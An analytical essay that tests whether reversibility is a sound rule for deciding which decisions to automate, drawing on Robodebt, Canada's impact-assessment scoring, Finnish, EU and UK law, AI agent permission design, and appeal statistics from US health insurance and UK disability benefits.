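# Is reversibility a sound criterion for deciding which decisions to hand to AI?

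## What does it mean for a decision to be reversible?

Governments and companies let software decide many things about people, such as whether an applicant gets a benefit or how much a former claimant owes. A common rule is that automated decisions should have low stakes and that the person affected should be able to have a mistake reversed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, calls for more scrutiny of seriously harmful decisions than of those with "short term impact" that are "more easily reversible". Whether the rule is right depends a good deal on what "reversible" means, and the word can mean at least three things.

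An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or in effect settles. The software may apply rules that somebody wrote, or it may be a trained model, which is a program that derived its own rule from past data. Official definitions differ on which cases count. The Ombudsman includes everything from machine learning to a program that calculates a payment rate from a formula in an Act. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers cases where an officer makes the final decision, but leaves out plain calculations and statutory rules that need no judgment. European law is narrower on human involvement, since Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that involve no meaningful human participation, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

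The wide sense fits the facts better, because a person can approve a decision that software has already settled. FST Media reported that officials in New South Wales collected unpaid fines through garnishee orders, which take money directly from whoever holds it for the debtor, usually a bank. Software checked each case against mostly numerical criteria. The state's Ombudsman found that if every "traffic light" came up green, the reviewer approved the orders without looking at anyone's file.

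### The route of a challenge

Suppose Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, writes to tell a former café worker that it overpaid her benefits two years ago and she owes $400. The program that calculated the debt compared two sets of income figures and got the answer wrong. Contesting the debt means asking for the decision to be changed, whether through a complaint, an internal review, a tribunal or a court.

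She first needs a proper notice. Under the Ombudsman's guide, agencies should give reasons in plain English, along with the findings of fact and the ways to appeal, and a printout of the outcome is not enough. If Centrelink sends her only an amount and a due date, she cannot easily tell whether the agency made a mistake or she misremembered.

The next step is internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision. Services Australia's *Explanations and formal reviews of a Centrelink decision* describes the process. She can ask for an explanation, which the agency aims to give within 14 days, or go straight to a formal review by an Authorised Review Officer, a staff member who can change the decision. The review is free, and for almost all payments she can request a review of a debt at any time. The agency aims to finish within 49 days but warns that its current backlog can make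 reviews take longer. She can have her repayments paused during the review, but only if she asks.

If the officer upholds the debt, she can go to a tribunal, an independent body that is simpler than a court and can remake an agency's decision. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *We can review a range of decisions made by Services Australia* describes an informal process that people can manage without a lawyer, with no fee for a first review. The tribunal takes her case only after the internal review. A second tribunal review may follow. After that she can go to a court, but only on a question of law, so a judge will not re-examine her payslips. The tribunal cannot consider compensation for the agency's defective handling of her case, so if the repayments made her miss her rent, she would have to pursue that in a separate claim.

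On paper, this route is generous because it costs little or nothing, usually has no deadline for debts, and leads to someone outside the agency.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

A decision is reversible in law if some body has the power to cancel or replace it. The café worker's debt qualifies. So do most other Centrelink decisions, as *Reviews and appeals* (2021), a Services Australia instruction for staff, recognises a right of review for almost all of them. This is good for claimants, but legal reversibility cannot help anyone choose which decisions to automate if nearly every decision has it.

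Reversibility in practice is a stronger condition, because it requires that the affected person can actually get the decision cancelled and be put back roughly where they were. If the café worker is frightened by the letter, pays the $400 and never asks for a review, her debt is not reversed, even though the law allowed it to be.

A deportation can be reversible in law but hard to reverse in practice. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a case about when courts should pause a deportation during an appeal, the government told the US Supreme Court that people who won their cases after removal got effective relief, including help to return and their earlier immigration status. The Court relied on this when it held that removal alone is not an irreparable injury. Three years later, the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) corrected the statement in a letter. The government had based it on emails between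 agencies. There had been no established procedure for return, people had to arrange their own transport, and anyone detained before removal could be detained again on arrival. The Department was no longer confident that the process had been as "consistently effective" as its brief implied, and it described a new directive meant to make return more dependable.

Even after a court uses its power to correct a deportation, the person may still be in another country. For David Gerbier this gap lasted eight years. *Immigration, deportation -- and no right to return?* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) recounts that the United States deported him to Haiti in 2002, that he later won his appeal, and that officials rebuffed his attempts to come back. A more recent case is still open. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in Colorado ordered the government to return a Guinean mother of three whom immigration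 officers had unlawfully deported to Ghana, where she had never lived. Her lawyer hoped the government would move quickly (Rahman, 2026, *Judge orders ICE to return deported woman, calls conduct 'disgraceful'*). Neither deportation is known to have been an automated decision.

Human rights law already distinguishes remedies that work in practice from those that exist only in law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) collects the Court's rulings on the right to an effective remedy, which repeatedly require rights to be "practical and effective" and not "theoretical or illusory". A remedy has to be accessible and prompt, and judges consider the applicant's personal circumstances as well as the law. In *Kadiķis v. Latvia*, a man spent fifteen days in custody while the authority responsible for his complaint had fifteen or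 thirty days to answer it, so the answer could come after his release.

The Court does not object to repair after the event as such. In a Swedish case about the disclosure of medical records, it accepted that a later claim for damages, alongside other legal action, was enough. Where someone faces a real risk of torture in the country of destination, though, it requires an appeal that automatically suspends the removal. So the timing of a remedy matters more for some harms than for others, and a small debt looks like one of the easier cases, since an agency can pay money back. (The guide concerns Convention rights, and it would be a stretch to read it as a rule about every $400 debt.)

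The third meaning concerns the operator. An agency may call its software reversible because it can withdraw the whole system. Withdrawal protects people who would have received letters later, but the café worker's debt remains until somebody removes it. To help her without waiting for her to ask, the operator must find and reverse every decision that shares the fault, which is called system-wide correction. The Ombudsman's guide lists ways to do this, including suspending the decisions, remaking them one by one, and waiving them all at once, and it urges agencies to plan for correction before they switch a system on. It also recommends keeping an audit trail for each decision and the ability to run old versions of the rules, because without them it may be hard to work out whom a fault affected.

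The power to withdraw a system also helps only once the operator knows that something is wrong. The detection lag is the time between the first wrong decisions and when the operator recognises the fault and stops the system. An agency that could switch its software off in an afternoon may have a detection lag of years.

### The argument under test

Written out as an argument, the case for automating low-stakes, reversible decisions has four premises:

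1. People notice when a decision about them is wrong.
2. Those who notice contest it.
3. A successful challenge restores them to where they were.
4. What remains uncorrected is small, because each stake is small.

If all four premises hold, occasional errors do little damage and automation brings savings with few drawbacks. Researchers can check each premise by looking at what the letters explained, counting how many recipients asked for a review, finding out what those who won their reviews got back, and adding up everyone else's losses.

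Each of the first three premises depends on the one before it. Let *n* be the share of wrong decisions that people notice, *c* the share of noticed decisions that they contest, and *r* the share of contested decisions that end with the person restored. The share of wrong decisions that appeals repair is then *n* × *c* × *r*, which can be low even when none of the three numbers is very low.

In an invented example, an agency sends out 100,000 debts of $400 each, and 5,000 of them are wrong. The error rate (the share of all decisions that are wrong, contested or not) is therefore 5 per cent. Of the 5,000 people with wrong debts, 2,000 notice the error, 1,000 of those contest the debt, and 800 of those win and get their money back. Another 1,000 people contest correct debts and lose. The contest rate (the share of adverse decisions that people contest) is 2 per cent, and the overturn rate (the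 share of contested decisions that change in the person's favour) is 40 per cent. Appeals have corrected 16 per cent of the errors, and the other 4,200 people with wrong debts have lost a total of $1.68 million.

The agency in this example cannot work out its error rate from its appeal statistics. Ninety-eight per cent of debts went uncontested, which could mean that people accepted them as correct or that they gave up. The agency cannot infer the error rate from the overturn rate either, because the people who contest their debts are not a random sample.

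Another difficulty with the fourth premise is that software errors tend to be correlated, meaning that they share one cause and affect many people in the same way. A tired clerk gets some files wrong and the next clerk gets different ones wrong, but a program with a faulty income rule makes the same mistake in every file that meets the rule's conditions. The total at stake can then be large even if little is at stake in each file.

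### Why failures of simple rules are evidence about AI

Much of the best evidence on these premises comes from software that nobody would now call AI. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging a year's income over fortnights, "wasn't an artificial intelligence system", according to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*. The royal commission on the scheme, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described its automation as extremely rigid, with coded rules that stayed the same until a person changed them. Rigid rules also caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly reclaimed money from thousands of families. It is fair to ask what such cases can reveal about a trained model.

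We can learn quite a lot about AI decisions from simpler software, because the four premises are mostly about what happens after the software has produced its answer. Whether the café worker notices the error depends on her letter and her records, and whether she contests it depends on her time, her nerve and the length of the queue. Her $400 refund depends on the agency's accounts department. All this stays the same if a neural network replaces the faulty income rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) accordingly asked for a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation wherever government automates decisions, whatever the technique.

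*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on machine learning and fairness, supports this reading. It distinguishes software that applies rules people have written, software that learns to imitate past human decisions, and software that learns its own rule for predicting an outcome. The chapter argues that many harms critics blame on machine learning already arise with hand-written rules. One is that people can supply only the facts a form has room for. In an American system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a patient because the patient was an amputee.

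If anything, AI may make the first premise less plausible, because people who do not know that a program judged them have little reason to suspect it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, found that people often do not know when AI is used in ways that affect them, and that its harms can spread very quickly and at a huge scale.

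The older, rule-based cases cannot show how often trained models go wrong, or in what pattern. Algorithms that learn from data behave far less predictably than hand-programmed ones, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The textbook chapter adds that a model can match human decisions closely overall and still make quite different errors, and that its accuracy can drop when the people it judges differ from those in its training data. In Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, one expert witness pointed out that generative AI can give different outputs for the same input. An agency that finds a faulty written rule can search its files for everyone who met the rule's conditions, but a fault inside a trained model may have no such conditions to search for. That would make it harder to correct every affected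 decision than in any of the rule-based cases.

Professor Anton van den Hengel, however, argued before the same committee that bias in AI is more transparent than human bias and easier to correct, since a machine can be tested for it directly. A trained model might also make fewer mistakes than the rule or the clerk it replaces. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the hypothetical agency above would send out 100 wrong debts instead of 5,000, and a weak appeal route would matter much less. The history of rule-based systems can show what happens to the people affected by the remaining errors, but not whether a given model is that accurate.

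## Who uses reversibility to decide what to automate, and why?

Canadian federal policy, Finnish administrative law, the EU's AI Act and recent guidance for AI agents all use reversibility, though not always in the same sense. The argument for it is mostly about how to use people's time.

### The case for the criterion

An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a month with a few dozen experienced officers cannot have an officer study every file, so it makes sense to choose the files where a human check does the most good. An early check does more good when nobody can fix a mistake later, because it is then the only protection the person affected gets. When the agency can fix the mistake later, an early check saves only the trouble of fixing it.

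Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for sorting employment insurance claims. The department runs Canada's employment insurance, and new employment records often oblige it to recalculate a claim. About 300,000 recalculations have arisen each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained the model on its own claims data to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the claims with no predicted change and give officers the rest, which would leave officers more time for people the department owes money. The model handles only claims that have ended or gone dormant, so a mistake would not interrupt anyone's current payments.

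Delay also harms people, sometimes irreversibly. A person who waits four months for a benefit may eventually receive the arrears, but may have borrowed at high interest or lost a flat in the meantime. Requiring a human to sign every decision can shift harm from people who receive wrong decisions to people who receive late ones.

The last argument for starting with reversible decisions is that they let an agency learn from its mistakes while it can still correct them. An agency can test software on old files, but it can learn how the software performs with real applicants only by using it on them. If it waits until it is certain, it may never get the evidence it needs. If it starts with decisions it can reverse, it can count the mistakes and fix them before deciding whether to go further.

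The point about attention can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *L* the loss to the person if it stands, and *q* the share of wrong decisions that later correction repairs. A check that catches every error prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L* × (1 − *q*). For a $400 debt with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the check is worth $20 if later correction repairs no errors, and close to nothing if it repairs all of them.

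However, *q* is the product *n* × *c* × *r* from the argument under test, which came to only 0.16 in the example of 5,000 wrong debts. The check would then be worth $16.80, so a debt that the law allows people to reverse would deserve almost as much attention as a permanent loss of the same size. The attention argument is valid, but it needs a high *q*, and a legal right of appeal does not guarantee one. (How many people use such rights is an empirical question, and the answer varies a good deal between systems.)

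### Option value and two-way doors

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a version of this reasoning for nature conservation in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. They showed that a planner should count the expected benefits of irreversible development at less than their full value, because development removes the chance to act on what the planner later learns. This holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

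Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of $60 million if the valley it floods is of little value and a net loss of $40 million if the valley is precious, and the two are equally likely. Building now has an expected value of $10 million. If the planner can learn the valley's value by waiting a year, at a cost of $5 million, she can build only in the good case. Waiting then has an expected value of $25 million, which is half of $60 million, less the $5 million cost. Economists call the value of being able to wait and then choose "option value".

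If the planner could remove the dam after a year at no cost and get the valley back intact, she would do better to build at once than to wait. She could learn from the first year and remove the dam in the bad case. That plan is worth $30 million, leaving aside any loss during the first year, which is more than waiting is worth. The theory therefore supports bold action when a step is reversible, as well as caution when it is permanent.

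Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made the same distinction for managers in his 2015 letter to shareholders. Some decisions are one-way doors, he wrote, and deserve slow and careful deliberation. Most are two-way doors, which you can go back through if the result is bad. He complained that large organisations use the slow process for both, and so become sluggish and experiment too little. He also thought that companies that habitually rush through one-way doors fail before they get large.

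An agency with new software is in some ways like the planner with the removable dam, since it can switch the software off. But the planner learns the valley's value just by waiting a year. An agency cannot learn its error rate from complaints, so it has to measure it, for instance by having officers redo a random sample of decisions. The economic argument therefore supports a small trial with proper measurement much better than it supports a full launch with an appeals form.

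These cases also differ in who bears the losses. Arrow and Fisher's planner acts for society as a whole, and Amazon bears most of the losses from its own failed experiments. When a benefits agency tries out a program, the agency can stop it, but the claimants bear the losses until it does. The agency may therefore find a trial worth running when the claimants would not.

### Canada: four levels

Canada built reversibility into a general rule for government. Before a federal department launches a system that makes or supports decisions about people, it must fill in a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels, which determines the safeguards. According to the Government of Canada, about 97 institutions must comply, though not the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own statute.

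The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it read in 2024, described each impact level by the size, duration and reversibility of the likely impact.

| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration | Human role | Notice that a system is in use | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None required | None required | None required |
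| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | None required | Plain-language notice | None required |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | Plain-language notice and published documentation | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | Plain-language notice and published documentation | Treasury Board |

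Software could thus decide alone when the effects of a decision were at most "likely reversible", and a person had to decide once they were "difficult to reverse". At every level, departments had to tell people about any existing ways to challenge a decision. They also had to test for bias before launch and monitor outcomes.

Level I relied most heavily on the idea that people can get mistakes reversed, yet it was the only level where departments did not have to tell them that software was involved. Departments still had to publish an explanation of common results on their websites, but someone who does not know that a program handled her claim is unlikely to look for it.

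### How the Canadian score works

The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* stated that reversibility and expected duration distinguish the impact levels. However, a system's level depended on its percentage of the 126 points available across 51 risk questions: up to 25 per cent for Level I, up to 50 for Level II, up to 75 for Level III, and above 75 for Level IV. Reversibility was one topic among the 20 questions on impact, which together carried 42 points, compared with 44 for the questions about data.

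The answer on reversibility could have little effect on the total score, as it did for the employment insurance model. The model scored 30 points, which put it in Level I. The department's answer that the impacts were "reversible" added one point, and its answer that they would be brief added another. Questions about data added 18, including four each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems.

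Irreversibility alone could not raise a system to the levels where a human had to decide. A system with the maximum score on every impact question and zero on everything else would have scored 42 out of 126, or 33 per cent. That is Level II, where no person needed to take part. No real system would score this way, because a decision with such grave effects would also score points under other headings.

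The tool has since changed, and its description of the levels now fits the arithmetic better. On the page dated May 28, 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat classifies systems from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" and says that levels also vary with duration and reversibility, the context in which the system operates, and the risk in its data. It no longer says that reversibility and duration distinguish one level from another. The labels and percentage bands are the same as in 2024. The questionnaire has grown to 65 risk questions and 169 points, with 52 points for impact and 55 for data. The maximum impact score alone would now come to 31 per cent, which is still Level II.

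Under the scoring rules, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. For reversibility that is presumably "reversible", so a department that has never looked into whether its mistakes can be undone gets the same score as one that has checked and found that they can. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning suggests a more cautious rule, which would assign the highest score when the answer is unknown, because treating a permanent effect as temporary is usually a worse mistake than the reverse.

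The other rule takes 15 per cent off the risk score if a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, which are given for precautions such as audit trails, consultation and a recourse process. For example, a system with 95 of 169 risk points scores 56 per cent, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers it to just under 81 points, or 48 per cent, which is Level II. Under the 2024 directive, that would have removed the requirement for a human to make the final decision. This may be reasonable if the precautions work. But a department earns points just for having a recourse process, and the questionnaire for the employment insurance model had no question about how many people had ever used it.

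That questionnaire asked Employment and Social Development Canada to justify its answers on reversibility and duration. The department responded with a paragraph about reducing the backlog and letting officers concentrate on important cases. It used the same paragraph to justify its answers on rights and dignity. The paragraph gives a good reason to automate, but it doesn't address whether a claimant could get a mistake reversed.

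The department identified the worst case as a claimant who should have received a higher benefit but whose claim the model classed as unchanged. It put the model's accuracy on unchanged claims at 90 per cent, which could mean either that a tenth of the claims closed as "no change" should have changed, or that the model recognises nine in ten of the claims that need no change. The second reading would leave the number of wrongly closed claims unknown.

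An underpaid claimant could get the mistake fixed by asking, since an officer would then recalculate her benefit. But she would have little reason to ask, because her benefit would stay the same and, at Level I, nobody had to tell her about the model. The department's plan for officers to check a random sample of these claims is more reassuring because it does not depend on her noticing the mistake.

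### Canada's revised text

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) sets out proposed amendments beside the existing directive. The draft kept a phrase about reversibility in the description of every level, from "easily reversible" at Level I to "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV, and added the operating context and the sensitivity of the data. The 2026 assessment page uses the same factors, so this part of the draft appears to have survived.

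The draft would also have required notice at every level, closing the gap at Level I. Departments would have had to make recourse "timely, effective, and easy to access", while the older text required them only to provide the applicable options. They would have had to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides, and use those records to find and correct problems. Software could still have decided alone at Levels I and II, but with people involved in quality assurance and able to override it.

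These proposals are more interesting than the change in the wording of the levels because they address conditions that a reversibility test alone takes for granted. Notice affects whether people spot a mistake, and accessible recourse affects whether they contest it. A log of complaints could show that many people have the same problem. These proposals come from a consultation draft, however, and shouldn't all be treated as law. Departments had until June 24, 2026 to bring systems older than June 2025 into line with the directive, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from The Button Newsletter, a consultancy. The guide encourages governments to look for "high-volume, low-complexity" work to automate. That is sensible advice for saving money, but high volume also lets a small error affect many people.

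### Finland: no remedy, no automation

Section 53f of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to automate a decision about an individual only if that person can challenge it by seeking full redress from the same authority, or from another authority under the same data controller (the body responsible for the personal data). An authority may still automatically grant a request that concerns only the person making it, even if the decision can't be challenged.

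The KEHA Centre is a state agency that supports Finland's employment services. Its formal decision *Automated decision-making* (2024) explains how the condition fits with the rest of the law. Under section 53e, an authority may automate a case only if it needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already supplied that judgment. Cases can qualify because the answer follows directly from the statute and the facts, or because officials have long resolved every case of that type in the same way. The law also requires each automated decision to be labelled as such, which Canada did not require at Level I.

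When someone requests a review of an automated decision at Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, an official handles the request instead of software. Neither Traficom nor the KEHA Centre uses AI that learns from data to make these decisions. The KEHA Centre must also be able to show, for at least five years after a case closes, which rules resolved it and where an official took part. Such records would make it much easier to correct errors across the whole system.

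The exception for granted requests can do harm, because a favourable decision can hurt the claimant later. People rarely complain about getting what they asked for, but if the software grants a benefit at too high a rate, the agency may discover the overpayment and ask for it back, leaving the claimant in debt. She may be able to appeal the recovery, but by then she has probably spent the money.

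The employment statement is a harder test of the rule. When someone registers as unemployed, the employment authority issues a statement, which either Kela (the national social insurance institution) or an unemployment fund uses in its own decision about paying unemployment benefit. The KEHA Centre automates some of these statements, although jobseekers cannot appeal against them. A jobseeker can ask the employment authority to reconsider a statement, or wait for the benefit decision and appeal against that, first to the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and then to the Insurance Court.

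The KEHA Centre considers this enough to satisfy section 53f. That reading is defensible, because the request for reconsideration goes back to the employment authority and a later appeal can correct the payment. But suppose a jobseeker's statement contains an error. Kela sends the letter refusing her benefit, but the mistake is in another authority's document. To get it corrected, she has to work out which authority made the mistake, and she may have to go without the benefit in the meantime. The statement can be legally reversed, but only indirectly, and she might give up at any of the extra steps.

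Section 53f also sets no limit based on stakes, so it would allow software to make a very serious decision as long as the decision could be properly challenged. Section 53e keeps most such decisions away from software by banning the automation of individual judgment. Finland in effect relies on predictable rules to prevent errors and on appeals to catch the rest. This seems safer than relying on appeals alone, although a settled practice can be wrong, in which case the software will repeat the error.

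### The European Union: harm to rights does not count as reversible

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, which the European Commission can add to under Article 7. When adding a use, the Commission must consider, among other factors in Article 7(2), whether outcomes are "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct them. Under the same provision, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible.

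Under this exclusion, a wrongly refused benefit might breach someone's rights, and the refusal would then not count as "easily reversible", however quickly an appeal could overturn it. The exclusion also leaves reversibility with very little effect on the assessment, because the Commission can add a use to the list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. The outcomes that matter most in the assessment are therefore ones that cannot count as easily reversible under the Act. The drafters seem to have accepted reversibility as a general consideration, but not as an excuse for the harms they cared about.

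Another criterion in Article 7(2) is whether existing law already offers effective redress, but claims for damages are excluded, so the prospect of later compensation cannot make a use look safer. The European Court of Human Rights was more willing to accept damages as redress in the Swedish medical records case, though it was judging a past disclosure, while the AI Act concerns harm that has not yet happened.

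Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council adopted a simplified version of the Act in June 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products.

A separate proposal, still under consideration in March 2026, would clarify that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation lets a company automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. At least one submission supporting the change asks lawmakers to go further and limit Article 22 to decisions with significant and lasting effects. Protection would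 then depend on how long the effect lasts, and a company could argue that a refused loan has no lasting effect because the applicant can apply again.

### The United Kingdom: a right to contest in place of a restriction

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which the law firm Fasken (2025) lists among that year's main changes to data protection, became law on June 19, 2025. Its provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data when software alone makes significant decisions about people. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

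In return, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act applies these duties to "significant" decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects.

The UK therefore relies more on reversal than Canada does. Canada paired reversibility with low impact, so a decision had to look fairly minor before software could make it alone. The UK lets software alone make decisions that matter a great deal, and relies on the right to contest them to catch mistakes. It gives up the premise about small stakes and depends more on the other three. If few people contest, the remaining losses will not be small. A human who steps in also needs the time and authority to change the result, which the officials who approved garnishee orders by traffic light apparently lacked.

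### Actions by AI agents

A newer use of the criterion is in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages or making purchases. Developers need a test for when an agent should stop and ask for permission, because an agent would be nearly useless if it asked at every step and could do real damage if it never asked. An obvious candidate is whether someone can undo the next action.

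Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), list reversibility among the properties to consider before handing a task to an agent or a person. Sending an email or deleting a database is irreversible, unlike drafting the email or flagging a database entry. They recommend stricter controls on authority and liability for irreversible tasks. They list verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, as a separate property. The separation is useful because a change that is easy to undo may still go unnoticed.

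In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that about 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Its model Claude classified the actions with only a partial view of what happened outside the conversation, so the figure is rough.

If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a person would need to approve fewer than one action in a hundred, but those approvals would interrupt a much larger share of jobs. If an agent takes 100 actions to finish a job and each has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance that the job contains at least one irreversible action is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. Real actions are not independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share of jobs could be much lower,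 though it would still be far above 0.8 per cent.

A reversible action can also have an irreversible effect on somebody. If an agent suspends a customer's account by changing one field in a database, a colleague could undo the change in seconds, and a classifier would probably count it as reversible. But if the customer's rent payment fails in the meantime, restoring the account will not make the payment arrive on time.

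## How often do people contest decisions they could appeal?

The argument for automating reversible decisions depends on most mistakes being corrected later. Routine statistics rarely show what share of mistakes is corrected, but some organisations publish how many adverse decisions they made, how many were contested, and how many were then changed. These figures show that contesting is very rare in some systems and fairly common in others. They are much weaker evidence of how many decisions were wrong.

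### Health insurance in the United States

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's own coverage under Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all enrollees need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to cover a treatment before the patient gets it. Insurers made 52.8 million of these decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. An insurer that approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions, for example, has partly denied the request. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials they reconsidered.

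Appeals therefore changed about 9 per cent of all denials, and roughly 3.6 million denials went uncontested. The contest rate ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9 per cent at CVS Health.

People contest decisions far less often in the marketplace plans that individuals buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied claims from providers in the plans' networks and at least 262,982 appeals, a rate of about 0.3 per cent. Insurers upheld 165,863 of the appealed denials, which is 63 per cent, although KFF gives the share as 66 per cent. On either figure, a little over a third of appeals succeeded, overturning about one in a thousand of all denials.

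Unlike prior authorization requests, the marketplace claims are bills for treatment the patient has already had. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up 25 per cent of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims, and lack of medical necessity only 5 per cent. A clinic that misspelled a patient's name can correct the bill and send it again without appealing. KFF's count of denials leaves out claims that insurers paid on resubmission, but if the clinic files a new claim instead, the old one still counts as denied. So some of the 85 million denials were resolved through new claims, which the appeal figures don't include.

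Since March 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to publish how often they approve a non-urgent request after an appeal. The insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they receive, so nobody can calculate a contest rate from these figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 results from the largest companies and found overturn rates of 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in marketplace plans. An insurer that reports approving none of its appeals may have received none. The 67 per cent is not comparable with the 80.7 per cent for 2024, which covered all Medicare Advantage insurers and included urgent requests.

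It is hard to tell how much software contributed to these decisions, because the published totals don't separate denials by who or what made them. KFF notes that insurers use AI to review requests and suggests that such tools partly explain the median response time of about one day. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology. Without that breakdown, the figures can't show whether people contest denials by software more or less often than denials by nurses.

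### Disability benefit in the United Kingdom

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term disability or illness. It is a useful comparison because humans make the decisions. A health professional assesses the claimant, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions decides the claim. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the department to reconsider and can then appeal to a tribunal.

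The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions from January 2021 to December 2025. Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20 per cent of them and appealed 7 per cent to the tribunal. The department changed the award in 16 per cent of the reconsiderations it completed and conceded 19 per cent of the appeals before a hearing. The tribunal overturned the department's decision in 65 per cent of the cases it heard.

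The 20 per cent is not comparable with the American figures, because it is a share of all 3.6 million decisions, and 54 per cent of those were awards. If every request for reconsideration had come from someone refused outright, about 43 per cent of refusals would have been contested. Some requests come from people who received an award but thought it too low, so the contest rate for adverse decisions is between 20 and 43 per cent. That is much higher than in American health insurance, so low contest rates are not inevitable.

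The choice of denominator can make overturned decisions look rare or common. In November 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments a tribunal overturns, and Baroness Sherlock replied for the department that it was 3 per cent (UK Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment*, 2026). That figure divides the tribunal's reversals by all initial decisions, including awards that nobody disputed. Dividing them by the cases that reached a hearing gives 65 per cent, which is also correct. Adding the decisions that the department itself changed, on reconsideration or by conceding an appeal, would raise the 3 per cent to roughly 7 per cent, with some double counting, but none of these percentages is an error rate.

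PIP does have one automatic step. The department refuses a claim if the claimant does not return a form by the deadline, and the figures above exclude those refusals because they happen before any assessment. After the department changed the time allowed for the form in 2021, these refusals led to a rise in requests for reconsideration, and in July the share of reconsiderations that changed an award jumped. Here people did notice and contest a simple automatic rule. (It probably helped that they knew whether they had sent the form.)

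### What the appeal figures leave open

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients contest 10 per cent of them (1,000), and the insurer overturns 80 per cent of those (800). If a reversal means that the original denial was a mistake, at least 800 denials were wrong, and nobody has reviewed the 9,000 that patients didn't contest.

Two insurers could both report a contest rate of 10 per cent and an overturn rate of 80 per cent, even if appeals corrected very different shares of their wrong denials. Suppose each issued 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 were contested and 800 overturned. Insurer A made 180 mistakes among its 9,000 uncontested denials, so it issued 980 wrong denials in all and appeals corrected 82 per cent of them. Insurer B made 7,200 mistakes among its uncontested denials, so it issued 8,000 wrong denials and appeals corrected 10 per cent. Reversibility works rather well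 as a safeguard at Insurer A and hardly at all at Insurer B.

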